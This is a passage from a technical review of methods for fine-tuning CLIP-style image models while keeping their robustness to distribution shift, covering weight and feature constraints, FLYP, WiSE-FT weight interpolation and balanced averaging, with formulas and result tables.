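The two tuned models are almost equal on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but 19 points apart on ImageNet-R. Their training settings also differ, so the classifier's initialisation probably does not explain the whole gap. Even with the better initialisation, accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A still falls by about six points. The caption classifier initially misclassifies almost a third of ImageNet, which leaves plenty of error to drive changes in the lower layers.

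It is unclear whether LP-FT still helps CLIP when ordinary fine-tuning starts from a classifier built from captions. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, start their ordinary baseline this way and still treat LP-FT as the strongest earlier method. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, found LP-FT slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on four ImageNet shifts, at 46.6% against 47.0%. The probing stage may itself hurt CLIP, because it produces a classifier specialised in photographs. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, that classifier scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R, seven points below the one built from captions.

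(The absolute scores in Tian and colleagues are hard to compare with others. Their pre-trained CLIP gets 30.6% on ImageNet-A and 56.8% on ImageNet-R, about 20 points below the table above, yet nearly matches it on ImageNet-V2 and comes within three points on ImageNet Sketch. The two low sets cover only 200 classes, so they probably let the model choose among all 1,000.)

### Limits on how far the weights move

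A more direct way to protect the features is to restrict the weights that produce them. Let θ̃ be a layer's weights after an ordinary optimiser step, η the learning rate, and d = ‖θ̃ − θ₀‖ the layer's distance from its pre-trained weights. The table gives each method's rule, along with results from Tian and colleagues, who trained an image network to label every pixel of a photograph and tested it on clean images and on copies with fog, blur, noise or changed brightness. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions.

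| Method | Rule | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | θ ← θ̃ | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| Penalty on distance (L2-SP) | θ ← θ̃ − ηλ(θ̃ − θ₀) | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Lower learning rates for shallow layers | layer ℓ of L uses the rate η·ρ^(L−ℓ), with ρ < 1 | 72.1 | 54.5 |
| Frozen layers with small trainable adapters | θ ← θ₀ for the frozen layers | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| Projection (TPGM) | θ ← θ₀ + min(1, γ/d)(θ̃ − θ₀) | 72.6 | 57.0 |
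| Selective projection decay (SPD) | θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), only if c < 0 | 74.3 | 60.1 |

Every constraint improved both scores by a wide margin. This is unusual and suggests that ordinary fine-tuning was overfitting on this task. A task where ordinary fine-tuning does well on the reference data would be a harder test of the constraints.

L2-SP adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. At each step, the penalty multiplies the task vector θ − θ₀ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. This is like applying a very small WiSE-FT interpolation towards the pretrained weights at every step. The total shrinkage is hard to judge in advance because it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. With η = 3·10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, one step removes 0.0003% of the task vector, but 50,000 steps remove 14% of a change made at the start.

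Layer-wise learning rates slow the updates to shallow layers without changing the loss. With 12 layers and a per-layer decay factor of ρ = 0.8, the first layer's learning rate is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, of the last layer's. The shallow layers' weights can still move far from their pretrained values in a long run, since the loss has no penalty for doing so.

Freezing some layers sets their learning rate to zero and also saves memory. According to the talk abstract *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, tuning only selected parts of a model, such as the classifier or the embedding layers, can preserve pre-trained information and improve accuracy under distribution shift. Choosing which parts to tune is difficult.

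TPGM, an earlier method from the same group as SPD, confines each layer to a ball of radius γ around its pre-trained weights. If a step takes the layer outside the ball, TPGM moves it back to the surface, so a layer at distance 2 with a radius of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its displacement. An outer optimisation learns the radii while an inner one trains the weights. Tian and colleagues say that TPGM and its faster successor, FTP, are effective but resource-intensive or hard to control.

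SPD applies a penalty only to some layers at some steps. It computes

c = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀)

for each layer, where g is the current gradient and θ the weights before the step. A negative c means that gradient descent would take the layer back towards θ₀. If the layer keeps moving outwards anyway, it is probably because the optimiser carries momentum from earlier steps, and SPD then pulls it back. The strength of the pull depends on the ratio r = max(0, d − d_prev)/d, where d_prev is the distance before the step. If a layer goes from distance 1.00 to 1.05, λ = 1 returns it to 1.00 and λ = 2 to 0.95. This makes λ easier to set than in L2-SP. SPD takes a few lines of code and a copy of θ₀ in memory.

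Tian and colleagues compared L2-SP and SPD at 12 strengths each. They fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's clip art and tested it on clip art and four other styles.

| Method | λ | Distance from θ₀ | Clip art, reference (%) | Other styles, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP | 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
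| SPD | 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD | 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Two models here are both 0.34 from θ₀ but differ by four points under distribution shift. Total distance is therefore a poor guide to robustness, and it matters which layers move and when. The comparison does not show whether SPD's condition or its strength rule produced the gain, because SPD changes both.

L2-SP probably collapsed at λ = 0.1 because the run began with a new classifier and the penalty kept that classifier from learning. With a caption classifier, an excessive penalty should leave the CLIP model close to its pre-trained state and preserve its zero-shot accuracy, which is unlikely to be as low as 15%.

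In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) place more emphasis on how far tuning moves the weights from their starting values. They tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and measured ‖θ − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖, which was 0.38 after ordinary tuning and 0.11 with TPGM. Across the methods they tried, this ratio correlated with remaining zero-shot accuracy at −0.82. But most of the methods with large distances train on adversarial images, which could lower zero-shot accuracy independently of distance. Their own method, GRACE, adds small trainable components to frozen weights and penalises sharp loss and unstable features. They designed it for accuracy on reference, shifted and adversarial images together.

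### Keeping CLIP's own training objective

Goyal and colleagues question the loss itself. CLIP learned by matching images to captions, and ordinary tuning switches to cross-entropy over a fixed list of classes. Their method, FLYP, turns each label back into a caption ("a photo of a lemon") and continues with the original contrastive loss. For a batch of N images with features gᵢ and captions with features tᵢ, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

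−Σᵢ log [exp(gᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gᵢ·tⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp(gᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ·tᵢ)]

The first sum rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. FLYP trains all of the image and text networks, and the tuned model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does. FLYP needs no new data beyond the caption templates, but every training step includes the text network.

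The loss is flawed when a batch contains two images of the same class, such as two lemons, because it counts the second image's caption as a wrong answer for the first. A batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes has about 130 such pairs. When Goyal and colleagues tried correcting for these pairs, accuracy fell.

"Finetune Like You Pretrain" also tests two simpler explanations for FLYP's gains. One version trained both networks with cross-entropy, and another used the caption features as the classifier under cross-entropy. Both did worse than FLYP, so neither the extra trainable weights nor the structure of the captions accounts for the result. The contrastive loss itself seems to matter, though the paper does not explain why.

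On seven shifted sets, FLYP averaged 4.2 points more than ordinary tuning, and 1.8 points more on the reference data. Later comparisons are less favourable. Morelli and colleagues list scores for several methods on ViT-B/16, of which they measured only the last two rows themselves:

| Score (%) | ImageNet | Four ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, reference | FMoW, worst region |
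|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| Squared penalty on features | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

FLYP's advantage under distribution shift is 1.5 points on the ImageNet sets, one point on iWildCam and zero on FMoW. The gain is smaller most likely because the ordinary baseline is stronger.

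### Holding the outputs near the pre-trained model's

Most of the other methods minimise cross-entropy + λR, where R compares the tuned model with a reference copy. They differ mainly in what R compares.

CAR-FT uses captions that describe the kind of picture without naming the object, such as "a sketch of". The frozen text network turns these into a classifier of contexts, and

R = KL(p₀(context | x) ‖ p_θ(context | x))

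where p₀ comes from the frozen pre-trained image network and p_θ from the tuned one. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate.) Tuning must therefore preserve the model's ability to tell a photograph from a sketch, which cross-entropy on photographs alone gives no reason to keep. The extra cost is a set of context captions and a pass through the frozen image network at each step.

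*Lipsum-FT* replaces the contexts with M random texts. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) writes Lipsum-FT's R as (1/2M) Σᵢ (tᵢ·g_θ(x) − tᵢ·g₀(x))², where g_θ(x) and g₀(x) are the image's features in the tuned and pre-trained models. This is half the average squared change in the match between an image and a text.

CAR-FT is close to ordinary fine-tuning with an added context term, so the table above serves as a rough ablation of that term. Adding it is associated with a gain of 3.4 points on the ImageNet shifts and 1.4 points at new wildlife sites, but a loss of 1.4 points at the old sites.

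CaRot keeps FLYP's contrastive loss and adds self-distillation. A second copy of the model, the teacher, holds a running average of the weights,

θ_avg ← mθ_avg + (1 − m)θ

with m just below 1, and R contains KL terms that keep the trained model's outputs near the teacher's. Another term raises the smallest singular value of the covariance of the image features, which discourages features that merely duplicate one another. Both networks train, and nothing stays fixed, since the teacher drifts away from θ₀ along with the model. The extra cost is the teacher's memory and its pass over each batch.

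These additions gain three points over FLYP on the ImageNet shifts but lose 13 points in FMoW's worst region and 17 on its reference data. The table does not show which addition is responsible. The loss on the reference data seems more likely to come from a constraint that stopped the model from learning the task, or from a poorly chosen setting, than from a failure to generalise. Whatever the cause, a method that works on ImageNet may not work on satellite images.

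Yuan and colleagues object that similar weights or features on the tuning images do not guarantee similar behaviour on other images. Their method, FRR-FT, compares the whole model's outputs, f_θ and f₀, on altered images x̃, which they make from the tuning images with random edits (a technique called RandAugment). The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · mean |f_θ(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x̃))

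The λ₁ term keeps the tuned model close to the frozen one on altered images, and the λ₂ term keeps the tuned model's predictions stable when an image changes. The method needs no outside data, but every training step requires a pass through the frozen model and a second pass through the tuned one.

In the ablation, each term improved on ordinary fine-tuning, the λ₁ term helped more than the λ₂ term, and using both worked best. Yuan and colleagues report that earlier penalties help only some CLIP architectures, while theirs helped all four they tried, including a ResNet-50. However, random edits are synthetic shifts, so they approximate natural ones poorly.

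In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also penalise outputs, but do not compare them with θ₀. They fit polynomials to the model's predictions along lines between data points and discourage the higher-degree terms. They report gains on tasks including fine-tuning CLIP-like models.

### Holding the image features in place

The simplest penalty of this kind is the squared change in an image's features,

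R = ‖g_θ(x) − g₀(x)‖²

Some fine-tuning methods, such as LDIFS, penalise changes to the model's image features. This requires a frozen copy of the original image network but no text. L2-SP instead penalises changes to the weights themselves. Because a feature penalty measures how a weight change affects the features of actual images, the weights can move freely as long as those features stay the same.

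Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to be more selective than this. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the pre-trained model's features. For ViT-B/16 it expands the 512 numbers for an image into 2,048, sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and reconstructs the original 512 from those. Many of the 2,048 entries correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. The autoencoder then stays frozen. If r is an image's feature vector, s its list of entries, W_d the matrix that maps entries back to features, and Δ the change from the pre-trained model, the added loss is

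λ₁‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + (λ₂/p) Σₖ |sₖ|, with the sum over entries that were zero before tuning

where p is the number of entries. The λ₁ term restricts feature changes to those the autoencoder can express, and the λ₂ term discourages the use of new entries. What remains cheap is changing the strength of entries already in use. In one example, pre-trained CLIP took a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, both the "schooner" and the "pirate ship" entries were still active, but the second was now stronger, and the model got the image right.

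Training the autoencoder on ImageNet took about 70 minutes on one A100 GPU, including the time to store the features, while ten epochs of fine-tuning took about 18 hours. Each step took about 2% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen network adds nearly 600 MB of memory.

In the ablation, the autoencoder adds little robustness over simpler penalties on the features. SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on the four ImageNet shifts, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs. When Morelli and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a penalty on absolute changes in the features, the average was 64.3%. It was 64.5% with a penalty on squared changes and with one based on principal components. They say that limiting feature drift recovers most of the robustness. The autoencoder can also lower accuracy. With 32 active entries instead of 16 and the other settings unchanged, accuracy on ImageNet-R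 fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, compared with 78.6% for the squared penalty.

The autoencoder may be more useful where the pre-trained model is weak. At new wildlife sites, SAE-FT scored 38.1%, while the squared penalty scored 34.7%, slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT's standard deviation there was 1.6 points, so its advantage is probably real, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

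On this architecture at least, limiting changes to the features of photographs was enough to protect those of paintings, although Yuan and colleagues claim that protection should extend to simulated shifts. The squared penalty compares features only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, yet the tuned model scored 78.6% on renditions, against 77.7% for pre-trained CLIP. The benefit grows with the quality of the starting model. For the larger ViT-L/14, ordinary tuning averaged 65.2% on the four shifts and SAE-FT averaged 76.0%. SAE-FT was also 1.8 points better on ImageNet.

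### What a constraint costs

All these methods rely on the pre-trained model already having most of what the task needs. If it doesn't, the constraint hinders learning. DomainNet includes a set of quick doodles that CLIP handles badly. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on the doodles, ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.7% on new ones, SPD 66.8% and L2-SP 62.2%. SPD averaged 16.7% on the other styles, against 5.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, but a user who mainly wants to recognise doodles would be better off without it. Kumar and colleagues report a similar trade-off for LP-FT on satellite images, where it scored 4.7 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on North American images and 4.8 points higher on images from Africa and Europe.

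With a good starting model and a well-chosen penalty, the trade-off is smaller. When Morelli and colleagues raised SAE-FT's overall strength from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5% and average shifted accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Choosing the strength by ImageNet accuracy would give 50, the weakest they tried. For L2-SP on clip art, the same rule gives λ = 10⁻⁶, which is practically no penalty. SPD is an exception, since its reference and shifted accuracy both tended to rise with λ in the clip art experiment.

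Each strength needs its own training run, so trying several takes a lot of compute. Morelli and colleagues needed eight runs to compare six strengths of SAE-FT, because they ran one of the six three times. At about 18 hours per run, this took roughly 143 hours on an A100 for one model and one dataset. Methods with two strengths to set, such as FRR-FT, need more runs. A grid of five values for each would take 25 runs, or about 450 hours at the same speed, before any repeats with other random seeds. The user also has to decide before training how much reference accuracy to give up, and changing that decision requires another run. With WiSE-FT, a single run supplies the weights for every value of α.

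## Interpolating between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights

WiSE-FT fine-tunes a model in the usual way, then moves its weights part of the way back towards their pre-trained values. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running the pre-trained or fine-tuned model.

### The procedure

Wortsman and colleagues give the method in a few lines of code. It has three steps:

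1. Load θ₀ and θ₁ and check that they match. Every weight in one file needs a counterpart with the same name and shape in the other.
2. Compute τ, and then θ₀ + ατ for every layer, including the classifier. With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.20 to 0.28 during tuning becomes 0.24.
3. Load the new weights into the network, measure its accuracy, and repeat for other values of α. Wortsman and colleagues used 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

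The formula θ₀ + ατ equals the weighted average (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. A useful test of the code is to check the scores at α = 0 and α = 1, which should match those of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models respectively.

The published code compares only the names of the weights, which is not enough for the first step. Two classifiers with matching weight names can still list the classes in different orders, which makes their average meaningless. Their scales must also agree. CLIP multiplies its class scores by a learned constant, the temperature parameter, before turning them into probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues build this constant into the caption classifier before tuning and leave it out afterwards, so both classifiers produce similar kinds of scores. For ALIGN, they first rescaled the pre-trained model so that its probabilities were calibrated on the ImageNet training set.

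### Results on ImageNet and its shifted sets

For ViT-L/14@336px with all layers tuned, part of the published grid looks like this:

| Accuracy (%) | α = 0 (pre-trained) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.40 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
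| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

(The paper's main table puts the pre-trained average at 73.4%, because of small differences on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.)

At α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy is 86.8% and average shifted accuracy is 76.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers scores 0.6 points lower on ImageNet and 8.3 points lower under shift. The gains are largest where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy most, at 14.5 points on ImageNet-A and 9.6 on ImageNet-R, compared with 2.7 on ImageNet-V2. The averaged model also beats both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models on all five shifted sets, so it does more than recover the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Choosing between the two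 models at random for each image would give 81.4% on ImageNet and about 71% under shift, both more than five points below the averaged model.

At α = 0.40, the averaged model matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet and is 8.7 points more accurate under distribution shift. At every α on the full grid from 0.45 to 0.75, it is more accurate than both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, on ImageNet and under shift. A trade-off remains within that range, because accuracy under shift peaks at α = 0.35, while ImageNet accuracy peaks between 0.60 and 0.70.

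Averaging also changes which kind of tuning gives the more robust model. Before averaging, it is tuning only the last layer, with 72.6% accuracy under shift against 68.6% for tuning all layers. At α = 0.5, the last-layer model reaches 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, and the model with all layers tuned is ahead on both. Choosing the more robust model before averaging would therefore mean discarding the one that performs better afterwards.

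A gentler training run does not seem to be a substitute. On ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the stopping point and a penalty on distance from θ₀, and none of these matched the WiSE-FT curve. The only thing that did was another form of weight averaging, a running average kept during training like the one in CaRot's teacher. If that average starts at θ₀ and keeps a share m of its old value at each step, then after T steps it equals

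mᵀθ₀ + (1 − mᵀ)θ̄

where mᵀ is m to the power T and θ̄ is a weighted average of the weights that the run passed through. This is WiSE-FT applied to θ̄ with α = 1 − mᵀ. For a run of 25,000 steps, m = 0.9999 gives α = 0.92 and m = 0.99997 gives α = 0.53. The practical difference is that a user has to fix m before training, but can choose α afterwards.

### New places and video frames

Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts outside the ImageNet family. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are re-creations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last two rows are sets of video frames, for which they tuned only the last layer.

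| Score (%) | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, reference accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam, reference macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
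| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |

The two WILDS results are the most surprising. The pre-trained model is nearly useless at new wildlife sites, yet moving the fine-tuned weights halfway back to it raised the score there by 6.2 points. Recovered zero-shot skill is unlikely to explain this, because there was so little to recover and the score at the old sites also rose, by 3.7 points. A more likely explanation is that a low zero-shot score partly reflects captions that fit the task badly. CLIP's image features may separate the species fairly well even when the species names are poorly matched to those features. Averaging the weights would then undo some overfitting in the features while keeping most of what the classifier learned.

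Interpolation also helps when there is no distribution shift, which is consistent with this explanation. On the reference test sets of ImageNet and six other datasets, including textures, cars and food, interpolating at α = 0.5 scored 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

On YTBB-Robust, the default α = 0.5 recovers most of the 29 points lost in fine-tuning, but the resulting model still scores six points below the original CLIP.

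### How much the choice of α matters

Wortsman and colleagues report that, for the two CLIP models they studied most closely, the best α improves the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy by only 0 to 0.4 points over α = 0.5. This mean changes slowly near the middle of the α grid because one accuracy rises while the other falls. The best α adds more on individual test sets, up to 2.4 points on ImageNet-A for ViT-B/16.

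In their grids for other models, 0.5 is not always close to the best value. The second column of this table gives the fine-tuned model's lead over the pre-trained model on the same combined score.

| Model, all layers tuned | Lead of the fine-tuned model (points) | Best α | Loss from using α = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | −2.9 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.5 |
| BASIC-M | 1.7 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.0 |
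| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.0 |
| ALIGN | 6.1 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.5 |
| ViT-H/14, pre-trained on JFT-300M | 8.5 | 0.70–0.80 | 1.1 |

The best α almost always rises with the fine-tuned model's lead, which makes sense because the better model should get more weight. As a rough rule, this suggests starting at α = 0.5 for a new model and moving towards the pre-trained or fine-tuned model, whichever is clearly stronger on the mix of data that matters. Six models are too few to establish more than a pattern, and applying the rule requires at least a guess at accuracy on shifted data.

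The amount of tuning data matters for the same reason. When Wortsman and colleagues tuned the last layer on one image per class, the pre-trained model beat the tuned one and small values of α worked best. With more images per class, larger values worked better.

Even where the combined score hardly changes, α = 0.5 can reduce accuracy that a user cares about. For ALIGN, it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3% while raising accuracy under shift by 3.4 points. For the JFT model, α = 0.8 raises accuracy under shift by 2.2 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points, which many users would prefer to the default.

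### Averaging weights as averaging outputs

When tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Let g be an image's features, W₀ the caption classifier and W₁ the tuned one. Then

gᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)gᵀW₀ + αgᵀW₁

The right-hand side is an ordinary ensemble, which combines several models' outputs, and this explains how the result can be better than either model alone. In an invented example, the pre-trained model scores a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 3 for "orange", while the tuned model scores it 3.5 and 4. The averages are 4.25 and 3.5, so averaging corrects the tuned model's mistake. When the two models disagree, the average tends to favour the prediction of the one with the larger margin between its top scores.

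An ensemble of this kind works well if each model has larger margins than the other on the data it handles best. Wortsman and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tuned only the last layer. The tuned model had the larger average margin on ImageNet, while the pre-trained model had the larger one under distribution shift. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the averaged model agreed with the pre-trained model more often than with the tuned one, except on ImageNet-V2.

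Combining two models can help even when they are unrelated. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a network of a different design that other researchers had trained separately. Weighting the two equally raised the EfficientNet's average accuracy under distribution shift from 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. The shifted accuracy is only one point below what WiSE-FT reaches with ViT-L/14@336px, so much of WiSE-FT's benefit probably comes from combining two models that make different mistakes. Weight averaging has the advantage of needing only one pass through one network, while averaging outputs requires running both.

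For a network with all layers tuned, the equality holds only if the outputs change linearly with the weights between θ₀ and θ₁. In that case

f(θ₀ + ατ) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀτ

where ∇f(θ₀) is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. Setting α = 1 shows that ∇f(θ₀)ᵀτ = f(θ₁) − f(θ₀), and substituting this gives (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁) again. Real networks only approximate this, and Wortsman and colleagues observed a difference between the two kinds of averaging in practice.

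### The line between the two sets of weights

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually fails. For example, a network with weights (u, v) and output u·v·x gives the output x with weights (1, 1) and also with (−1, −1), but the average of these weights is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input. If fine-tuning instead moves the weights a short way, from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.9), the output changes from x to 1.08x. The averaged weights (1.1, 0.95) then give 1.045x, almost the same as the averaged output of 1.04x.

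Large networks behave similarly. According to earlier work that Wortsman and colleagues review, averaging two networks that started from different random weights produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one. Averaging works much better when the two share part of their training or were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Researchers call it linear mode connectivity when error stays low along the whole straight line between two sets of weights.

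The usual definition assumes that both ends have similar accuracy, which is not true of a pre-trained and a tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compare each point on the line with the coin-flip baseline:

Acc(θ₀ + ατ) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

On ImageNet and the five shifted datasets, CLIP satisfied this condition for every α tested. On each of the six datasets, the averaged model also outperformed both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models for at least one α.

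These observations about particular models don't explain why models along the line perform so well. One conjecture in the earlier work is that training leaves each solution near the edge of a broad region of low error, so a point between two solutions lies closer to the middle. Wortsman and colleagues treat the shape of this region, and how error on reference data relates to error on shifted data within it, as open problems.

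### Mistakes that cancel

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that on each of five shifted test sets, a substantial share of the images WiSE-FT classified correctly were ones that both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model had misclassified. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than WiSE-FT's gain over the better of the two models. Choosing the right model for each image could not produce these corrections, so the averaged model must be combining partial evidence from both.

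Their explanation divides features into two kinds. An invariant feature, such as an animal's shape, goes with the label everywhere. A spurious feature, such as the background, goes with the label in the tuning data but may not elsewhere. Suppose that in the training photographs dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model relies on shape and background, another on shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

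| Class score | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model is wrong, but in a different direction, and the part they agree on wins.

Lin and colleagues model this with three classes. Under shift, each spurious feature keeps its usual value with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes the value typical of a randomly chosen class, so it points to any given wrong class with probability p/3. Suppose two networks each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. In a single network, a given wrong class can win outright only if all three spurious features point to it, which has probability (p/3)³, or 2.7% when p = 0.9. The average of the two networks uses four invariant and six spurious features, so at least five of the six spurious features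 must point to that class, which has probability 1.1% for the same p.

More generally, let each network use n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, again with no overlap. Shifted accuracy is then F(t) for each network and F(√2·t) for the average, where F is an increasing function and

t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s

In this account, using more spurious features helps as long as they differ, because each one then has less influence on the answer. Removing spurious features, as is usually advised, also helps.

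The same model gives a reason why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs under shift. It treats a network as a feature selector followed by a classifier, and weight averaging averages both parts. A feature that both networks use appears twice in the summed selectors and twice in the summed classifiers, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one network uses, compared with twice as much under output averaging. This extra emphasis helps if the shared features are mostly invariant, but it can hurt if they are mostly spurious.

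To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which each digit comes with 32 coloured patches that predict the label in training but are unreliable in testing. Two networks with different random starts scored 71.1% and 71.8% at p = 0.70, and the average of their outputs scored 78.6%. At p = 0.90 the scores were 26.0%, 26.6% and 29.3%. When there was only one coloured feature, both networks learned it, and averaging their outputs helped little.

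This experiment supports the account for output averaging between independent networks, but it is weaker evidence for WiSE-FT, whose two models share a starting point and probably many features. The corrected images are also weaker evidence than they appear, because averaging can correct a prediction whenever both models rank the right class second behind different wrong ones, whatever the reason for their errors. Heat maps in the paper suggest that the pre-trained and tuned CLIP models attend to different parts of an image, but a few heat maps cannot show that the differences are spurious features as the theory defines them.

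### When the fine-tuned model is overconfident

The cancellation above only works if both models produce scores of similar size. If the second model in the animal example gave scores five times as large, they would be 2 for dog, 0 for cow and 3 for camel. The averages would then be 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, so the combined prediction would be camel.

Lin and colleagues found this imbalance in CLIP. The pre-trained model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its top class, was close to its accuracy. The fine-tuned model was far too confident, especially under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was 37% but its average confidence was above 70%. Its errors therefore have too much influence when the two models are averaged.

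This seems to contradict the finding that the pre-trained model has the larger margins under shift. But Wortsman and colleagues compared raw scores after tuning only the last layer, while Lin and colleagues compared probabilities with accuracy after tuning all layers. Tuning all layers may well cause the overconfidence.

The standard fix for overconfidence is to divide a model's scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. This is a poor fit for WiSE-FT because it averages weights, and a constant fitted on reference data corrected too little under shift. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tune the model in a way that makes it less confident, then average the weights as usual. They call this BANG (balanced averaging). It uses one or both of two common techniques, label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 80% and spreads the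 rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

| ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | ImageNet, before averaging | Shifted, before averaging | ImageNet, after averaging | Shifted, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 54.3 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 56.8 | 81.5 | 64.7 |
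| Both | 82.9 | 56.6 | 81.6 | 64.9 |

With both techniques, the averaged model scores 1.9 points higher than plain WiSE-FT under distribution shift. The gain is six points on ImageNet-A, where the overconfidence was severe. However, the tuned model was already 2.8 points better under shift before averaging, so the table alone cannot show that lower confidence caused the gain.

In a more convincing test, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging, and the result came close to BANG's without Mixup or label smoothing. Dividing the weights also reduces the tuned model's share in the average, much as a smaller α does. But plain WiSE-FT does not exceed 63.5% under shift on this model at any α, so the smaller share is probably not the whole explanation.

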